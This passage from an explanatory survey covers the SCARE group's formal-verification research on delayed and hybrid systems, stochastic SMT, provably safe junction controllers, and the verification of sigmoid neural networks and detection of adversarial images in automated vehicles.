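Those methods assume that a measurement is exactly r seconds old. For a SCARE thesis, Erzana Berani Abdelwahab instead studied distributed delay, where the controller receives a weighted average over a past interval, for example of all positions between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds ago. In *Delayed Hybrid Systems*, Abdelwahab (2019) argued that this model is more relevant and possibly easier to analyse, because averaging smooths the signal.

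Abdelwahab and Fränzle turned this idea into a sampling method in their 2021 paper *A Sampling-based Approach for Handling Delays in Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. According to Olderog and colleagues, the method requires that the delay be distributed and that the feedback signal be band-limited, meaning that it contains no frequencies above some limit. By a classical theorem, regular samples determine such a signal completely if more than two are taken per cycle of its highest frequency.

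If the car's feedback contains no frequencies above 4 cycles per second, ten samples per second are enough. About 15 numbers then describe a history of 1.5 seconds. The delay equation becomes an ordinary differential equation with more variables, which existing tools can handle.

Both conditions are reasonable for many physical channels, but neither is guaranteed. A sudden jump contains arbitrarily high frequencies, and hybrid systems can jump whenever they switch modes. Averaging turns a jump into a ramp, which weakens the high frequencies without removing them. The sampling theorem also assumes samples extending infinitely into the past and future. A safety proof based on 15 samples therefore needs a bound on the behavior those samples don't capture.

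In 2019, Abdelwahab knew of no established definition of hybrid systems with delays and no method for verifying such systems. The University of Oldenburg's list of SCARE projects includes defence dates for Mosaad (October 2019) and Yang Gao (April 2017), but not for Abdelwahab.

### Was SCARE's model checker the first?

SCARE's final report, as published by the DFG, describes "the first ever model checker for retarded differential equations", also called delay differential equations. However, ten years before the 2015 paper, *Methods for Safety Verification of Time-Delay Systems* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2005) had already shown how to prove such systems safe using barrier certificates. A barrier certificate assigns a number to each possible history. The number is at most zero at the start, is positive in every unsafe situation and never rises along a trajectory, so the system can never become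 unsafe. For equations built from polynomials, a computer can search for a certificate automatically.

Fränzle's co-authors knew this work. The slides for Chen's 2019 talk *Taming Delays in Dynamical Systems* list it ahead of the 2015 paper among the few automatic methods for systems with delayed feedback. Chen and colleagues also discuss work by Giordano Pola and colleagues, who used finite-state models to approximate certain stable control systems with delays. SCARE's claim is therefore too broad if "model checker" means any automatic safety proof for delay equations. It may be true if the term means only a tool that follows the equation's solutions from one time segment to the next and checks them against a specification.

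Outside SCARE, mathematicians have gone much further with computer-assisted proofs about delay equations. For example, Wright's conjecture says that every positive population in the population model settles at 1 if r is at most π/2. Chen and colleagues described it as unsolved in 2016. van den Berg, Breden and colleagues (2026) list it as resolved in *Computer-assisted proofs of periodic solutions of state-dependent delay equations beyond perturbative regimes*, and call computer-assisted proofs for constant delays well established. Another such proof followed in November 2026, in *Star-shaped periodic solutions of a system of delay differential equations*.

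The new results of van den Berg and colleagues concern delays that depend on the system's state, as in a machine tool whose delay changes with its speed. They compute an approximate repeating solution as a sum of sines and cosines, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. By October 2026 they had done this for three examples, the first such proofs for equations that are not close to simpler ones. These proofs show that one particular solution exists, but a safety proof has to cover every solution from a whole set of starting states. The 2016 method does so only for constant, known delays, while message delays on real networks usually vary.

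### Controllers that see old states

Another approach is to synthesise a controller that can handle the delay from the start. *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure* (2021), by Chen, Fränzle, Yangjia Li, Mosaad and Naijun Zhan, treats this as a game. The controller and its environment take turns, and the controller wins if the system never enters an unsafe state. With a delay of δ rounds, the controller has to choose its action based on the state δ rounds ago.

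A robot in a corridor might face a person who steps left or right in every round. The robot must step to the other side to avoid a collision. If it sees the person's step immediately, it always wins. If it sees the step one round late, it has to guess. The person can't be sure of a collision either, so neither side has a strategy that guarantees a win.

The robot knows its own past actions, so it can combine the old state with the actions it has chosen since then and look for an action that is safe whatever the environment did in the meantime. This turns the game into a much larger one without delay. With 100 states and four possible actions, there are 100 × 4⁵ = 102,400 combinations for a delay of five rounds and about 105 million for a delay of ten.

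Chen and colleagues build the large game in stages. Their algorithm solves the game without delay, deletes everything that loses, adds one round of delay and repeats. The deletions are safe because a controller that can win with a delay of three can also win with a delay of two by ignoring the newest information, so any combination that loses at a short delay also loses at a longer one. If 60 of the 100 states survive the first round, each with two safe actions on average, the next round starts from 120 combinations instead of 400.

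In Chen and colleagues' benchmarks, a simple program that lists states one by one outperformed leading synthesis tools, which handle whole sets of states at once, once delays were more than trivial. They also extend the approach to networks that deliver messages in the wrong order or lose a limited number of them. The saving depends on how much the algorithm can delete, and in a game where nearly every action is safe, the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the delay.

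Some of this difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than the algorithm. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) proves that deciding whether a controller can win a safety game under every possible delay is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of them.

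### Choosing before or after a random event

When a system's environment behaves randomly, as wind does, a designer may accept a small probability of failure and needs to calculate it. An ordinary satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver only decides whether some values satisfy a formula. In 2008 Fränzle, Holger Hermanns and Tino Teige introduced stochastic SMT, in which some variables are chosen and others are random. At first, each of these variables could take only finitely many values. Yang Gao's SCARE thesis extended the method to variables that can take any value in a continuous range, such as wind speed or sensor error.

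The order of the variables matters. Suppose that someone chooses x between 0 and 1, that y is a random number drawn uniformly from the same range, and that the goal is for the two to be within 0.1 of each other. With ∃ for a choice and R for a random draw, the two possible orders are:

- ∃x R y: |x − y| ≤ 0.1 has the value 0.2. Whoever chooses x doesn't know y, and even a good choice such as 0.5 succeeds only if y falls between 0.4 and 0.6.
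- R y ∃x: |x − y| ≤ 0.1 has the value 1, because whoever chooses x can simply copy y.

In general, the value of such a formula is a maximum over each chosen variable and an average over each random one, taken in the order the variables appear. If a controller can measure a disturbance before acting, its choice comes after the random variable for that disturbance. Delay can put the choice before the random variable, because the controller may have to act before the measurement arrives.

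A formula for a hybrid system contains a choice and a random draw for each time step, followed by the condition that the system reaches an unsafe state. If the choices represent every decision the system or its surroundings might make, the formula's value is the highest possible probability that the system reaches an unsafe state within those steps.

A program can't try every value in a continuous range, but it can work with intervals. In the first formula, any y between 0.42 and 0.60 is close enough to every x between 0.50 and 0.52, and no y outside 0.40 to 0.62 is close enough to any of them. The probability of success is therefore between 0.18 and 0.22 for every x in this interval. If the program does the same for all 50 intervals of this width, it finds that the value of the whole formula also lies between 0.18 and 0.22. Smaller intervals bring the bounds closer together.

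These bounds are guaranteed, unlike the estimates from random simulations that Kröger and Fränzle proposed for Bayesian hybrid automata. They already show that the probability is below 0.25. But the exact probability here is 0.2, and if the specification allows at most 0.2, the upper bound may stay slightly above that limit however small the intervals become. The program would then never return an answer.

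The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. With 50 intervals per variable, two variables give 2,500 combinations, but six give more than 15 billion. Three time steps with one choice and one random draw each are enough to produce six variables. A solver can rule out many combinations without examining them individually, but long time spans remain difficult. The result also depends on the assumed distributions. In the first formula, if y is actually always between 0.8 and 1, choosing x = 0.5 never succeeds, although the calculated probability of success was 0.2.

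## Proving properties of traffic manoeuvres and neural networks

Cars keep arriving at and leaving a road junction, so a safety proof can't assume a fixed set of vehicles. Including the physics of every car would also make the proof very long. *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) leaves out the physics and describes motorway traffic only by which car occupies which stretch of road. Its Multi-lane Spatial Logic became the basis of SCARE's work on traffic. Maike Schwammberger's thesis develops a version for junctions, Urban Multi-lane Spatial Logic (UMLSL).

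### Reserved and claimed road space

Every car in UMLSL has a reservation, which is the space the car occupies plus its braking distance. A car 4.5 metres long that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 metres to stop, so its reservation is 10.75 metres long. Safety means that no two reservations overlap. Two cars can violate this condition while still several metres apart, but as long as they meet this condition, each can make an emergency stop at any moment.

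A car can also have a claim, which is space requested for its next move. Claims work like turn signals and may overlap briefly.

UMLSL formulas describe the surroundings of one car, named "ego". In them, re(c) stands for space that car c has reserved, cl(c) for space that it has claimed, free for empty road and cs for a part of a junction. The symbol ⌢ puts one stretch of road after another, and the brackets ⟨ ⟩ mean "somewhere in view". For example,

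⟨re(ego) ⌢ free ⌢ cs⟩

means that ego has empty road ahead of it and then a junction. The formula for collision freedom is

¬∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩

In words, there is no other car c whose reservation overlaps ego's.

Such formulas work only along a straight road, so they can't describe a car turning a corner. In *Distributed Controllers for Provably Life and Safe Car Manoeuvres*, Schwammberger (2019) handles turns by treating the lane on which ego arrives, the parts of the junction it will cross and the lane on which it leaves as one straight virtual lane.

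### One car at a junction

Suppose that two roads, each with one lane per direction, meet at a junction made up of four squares, c0 to c3. Car E wants to turn left across c0, c1 and c2, but car C is still on c2. E's crossing controller takes these steps:

1. When E comes within a set distance of the junction, with no car in between, the controller claims all three squares together. If cars could claim squares one at a time, four cars could each hold one square and wait forever for the next.
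2. It checks whether the claim overlaps any other car's claim or reservation. C has reserved c2, so the controller withdraws the claim and tries again later.
3. Once C has gone, the new claim overlaps nothing. The controller turns it into a reservation, unless E is in the middle of changing lanes.
4. E crosses the junction, and the controller gives up the squares when E reaches its exit lane.

The check in step 2 depends on the other cars' braking distances, which E's sensors can't measure. *Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres* (Schwammberger, 2017) therefore adds radio messages. E broadcasts a request for specific squares, and every car on the junction or approaching it from another direction answers yes or no. E withdraws its claim if any car answers no or doesn't answer. A car that has said yes refuses other cars' requests for the same squares until E has finished.

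### The argument for collision freedom

In *Distributed controllers for provably safe, live and fair autonomous car manoeuvres*, Schwammberger (2020) proves safety by hand, using induction. The proof starts from a traffic situation without overlapping reservations and shows that no possible step can create an overlap. Making a claim cannot make traffic unsafe, because safety concerns only reservations. Withdrawing a claim or a reservation only frees space. As the cars move, a separate distance controller keeps each reservation clear of the car in front. The remaining step turns a claim into a reservation, and the crossing controller allows it only if the claim overlaps nothing. The proof does not depend on the number of cars.

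A proof by hand can go wrong if a definition doesn't match what its author intended. Artmann (2020), in *Simulative Performance Evaluation of a Provably Collision Free Approach*, found such a mismatch while programming the controller. Under the published definition, a reserved square looks free to other cars until the reserving car's braking distance reaches it. A second car could therefore reserve the same square without noticing the conflict. Schwammberger confirmed that this was not the intended behaviour, and Artmann's program treats such squares as taken.

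The guarantee also depends on a long list of assumptions, which belong to Asm in SCARE's formula:

- Every car is fully autonomous and has the same set of controllers.
- No pedestrian or other road user enters a car's reserved space.
- The distance controller works, and it stops a car in front of the junction until the car has a reservation.
- Cars know each other's positions exactly, and radio answers arrive within a known time.
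- No crossing takes longer than a fixed limit, and junctions are far enough apart for a car to finish overtaking before the next one.
- No reservations overlap at the start.

In 2011, Sarah Loos and André Platzer had already verified a junction with the physics included. Their model has traffic lights and single lanes with one car on each, so it covers much simpler traffic.

### Liveness, fairness and a simulation

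The safety proof does not establish liveness, and Schwammberger points out that the 2017 controller can deadlock. Two cars can also block each other by claiming the same square, withdrawing together and trying again at the same moment.

*Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (Schwammberger, 2018) checks the motorway controller with UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks. The model has three cars and four lanes. Two of the cars drive almost side by side, so they must never move into the same lane. An additional automaton enters a state called "unsafe" if reservations overlap, and UPPAAL showed that no run of the model reaches this state. It also showed that the original controller isn't live, meaning that a car might never get to change lanes. Schwammberger extended the controller, and the new version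 passed both checks.

Schwammberger reports in a 2021 overview that UPPAAL verified liveness and fairness for junctions. Fairness here means that no car jumps the queue. These results are narrower than the safety proof because a model checker examines only the cars and lanes in its model. In the motorway model, all three cars also drive at the same constant speed.

Artmann tested the junction controller in a simulator that models both traffic and radio signals. The controller prevented all collisions when communication was least restricted. In harder tests with 500 vehicles per hour on each lane, there was about one serious conflict between reservations per 100 vehicles when signals faded slowly and buildings stood 30 metres away. This rose to 76 per 100 vehicles with buildings 2 metres away, and to more than 160 when signals faded quickly. Position errors of up to 2 metres led to some conflicts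 but no collisions, while message delays of more than 0.1 seconds led to both.

Artmann attributes the failures to the simple message protocol in the program, not to the controller's definition. The 2017 version might do better, because it treats silence as a refusal. But E expects answers only from cars that its sensors can detect, so a car hidden behind a building could still be a problem.

### What the logic can't decide

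A program can easily check a UMLSL formula against one traffic situation, but finding out whether any situation could make the formula true is much harder. An engineer might want to know, for example, whether a controller's conditions could ever allow two cars to reserve the same square. Heinrich Ody proved in 2015 that no algorithm can answer this question for every formula of Multi-lane Spatial Logic, even if the formulas don't mention lengths. A row of cars can represent a text of any length, and formulas can express grammatical rules for that text. An algorithm that answered the question would therefore also solve a problem about grammars that no algorithm can solve.

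Schwammberger notes that the result also applies to UMLSL. It rules out a fully automatic prover that always gives an answer, but particular formulas can still be proved. Sven Linker, for instance, has proved motorway safety properties with the proof assistant Isabelle, in which a person guides the proof and the computer checks every step.

Fränzle, Michael Hansen and Ody avoided the problem in the same year by limiting how many other cars each car takes into account. With this limit, an algorithm can decide every formula of the motorway logic. The limit is realistic because no car can process data about unlimited traffic. But according to Artmann, nobody had extended the method to UMLSL by 2020, and it wasn't designed to run in a moving car.

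Ody's SCARE thesis is about monitoring, which avoids the general question by checking whether a formula holds throughout one recorded sequence of traffic situations. Ody translates the recording and the formula into a statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. An algorithm can always determine whether such a statement is true.

Ody allows for imprecise data by assuming that each recorded time may be wrong by up to ε and each position by up to δ. The formula must then hold for every sequence within those limits. Suppose that the smallest recorded gap between two reservations is 2 metres and that δ is 0.5 metres. The two position errors could make the true gap 1 metre smaller. If the cars approach each other at 5 metres per second and ε is 0.1 seconds, the time error could reduce it by another 0.5 metres. This leaves at least 0.5 metres, so the monitor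 can confirm that the reservations didn't overlap. If δ were 1 metre, the errors could exceed the recorded gap, and the monitor couldn't confirm this.

The logic can also express traffic rules. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) uses it to write rules from the UK Highway Code as formulas.

### Systems as changing graphs

Okan Özkan's SCARE project deals with changing structure in a more general form. The state of a system is a graph, such as a set of computers and the links between them, and rules add or remove parts of it. In what Olderog and colleagues call a joint graph transformation system, some rules belong to the system and others to an environment that interferes with it, and an automaton determines which rules may be applied next. For example, the environment might cut a link and the system might then add a new one. Specifications can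 concern every run ("each broken link is eventually replaced") or the options open at each point ("a repair is always possible"). The graphs can grow without limit, so a program can't list them all. Özkan therefore studies well-structured systems, in which any step possible from a smaller state can be matched from a larger one. A finite set of small graphs can then represent infinitely many larger ones.

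### Neural networks with smooth activation functions

Some of the software in modern cars is trained on examples, so it has no hand-written rules to verify. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to the result. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A solver can therefore treat each unit that uses it as two cases of linear arithmetic.

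The sigmoid is a smooth alternative:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function rises from near 0 to near 1 in an S-shaped curve, and no finite number of straight lines reproduces it exactly. In *Functional Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems Containing Machine-Learnt Components* (2021), Moradkhani and Fränzle point out that most SMT solvers and specialised network verifiers of the time handled only functions made of straight-line pieces. They used iSAT because it can already reason about the exponential function.

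iSAT calculates with intervals. If x is between −1 and 1, σ(x) is between about 0.27 and 0.73. Now suppose that a network contains two identical units and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but plain interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.46 to 0.46, just as it does for the sensor values in RLola. If the specification requires the result to stay between −0.3 and 0.3, the solver can't prove it yet. It then splits the inputs into two halves, from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. For each half the range shrinks to about ±0.23, which completes the proof.

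As in stochastic SMT, splitting requires a lot of computation when there are many variables. For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, halving the range of each input once gives about 10^236 cases.

With iSAT, one formula can contain both the network and the physical system it controls. In the earlier example, a car travels at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 30 metres away. If a single unit takes a sensor signal x and sets the braking rate to 10·σ(x) m/s², the car hits the obstacle only if it brakes at 6.67 m/s² or less. The solver works backwards from this to find that a crash requires x to be at most about 0.69. A crash is therefore impossible if x is always between 1 and 2. If x can fall to 0.5, where the car needs about 32 metres to stop, the solver can return this case as a counterexample.

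The way the solver represents the sigmoid also matters. The sigmoid can also be written as e^x / (1 + e^x), but x then appears twice. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic on this form gives a range from 0.10 to 1.99, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1. In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (2022), Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, including Kröger and Fränzle, gave iSAT a dedicated rule for the sigmoid. They compared it with a version that builds the function from iSAT's existing operations and a version that approximates it. The dedicated rule did at least as well as the built-up version on every benchmark, and both clearly outperformed the approximation.

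Specialised verifiers can now handle smooth functions too. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the international competition for such tools every year from 2021 to 2025. It runs on graphics processors and can verify some image-processing networks with millions of parameters. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines instead of in a fixed interval. For x between −1 and 1, for example, the sigmoid lies between 0.465 + 0.197x and 0.535 + 0.197x. When a network subtracts two identical units, the terms with x cancel and the error is only ±0.07, without any splitting.

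Most proofs about image networks cover small changes to one particular image. For example, a verifier might show that a network still recognises a certain stop sign if every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. The proof does not cover a different photograph of a stop sign. Nobody can write down a formula for all images of stop signs, so there is no complete specification to verify the network against.

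### Detecting attacks and living with errors

Small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Nils Worzyk's SCARE thesis is about recognising such adversarial inputs with "internal attacks", in which the defender attacks each incoming image. An attacker usually changes an image only just enough to push it into the wrong class, so a small further change often moves it out again. An ordinary image usually needs a larger change to leave its class, so the size of the defender's change can reveal an earlier attack.

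Olderog and colleagues list this method among SCARE's highlights, but it does not guarantee that every manipulated image is detected. An attacker who knows about the detector can push the image further into the wrong class until it looks ordinary to the detector, although this makes the manipulation easier to see. False alarms are also a problem. A detector that wrongly rejects 1% of the images from a camera taking 30 per second raises 1,080 false alarms per hour.

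In 2018, Werner Damm, Fränzle, Sebastian Gerwinn and Kröger proposed a method for highly automated vehicles with learned components. It combines a statistical guarantee of how often a network makes mistakes on new data with knowledge about the rest of the vehicle's software and how physical objects behave. This gives probabilistic constraints from which a program can calculate low-risk manoeuvres.

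Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in at most 5% of images. If its errors were independent, it would miss the same pedestrian in three images in a row with a probability of at most 0.0125%. The software can also use the fact that a pedestrian can't disappear within a tenth of a second. But fog could spoil all three images at once, and then the probability might be close to 5%. It might even be higher, because the 5% figure applies only to conditions like those in the test data.

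This approach is meant to keep the whole car safe even though the network will sometimes be wrong. It requires reliable error rates, but not a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. Fränzle was still cautious three years later. In their 2021 article, Moradkhani and Fränzle wrote that common structures such as deep neural networks "still lack scalable automatic verification support".
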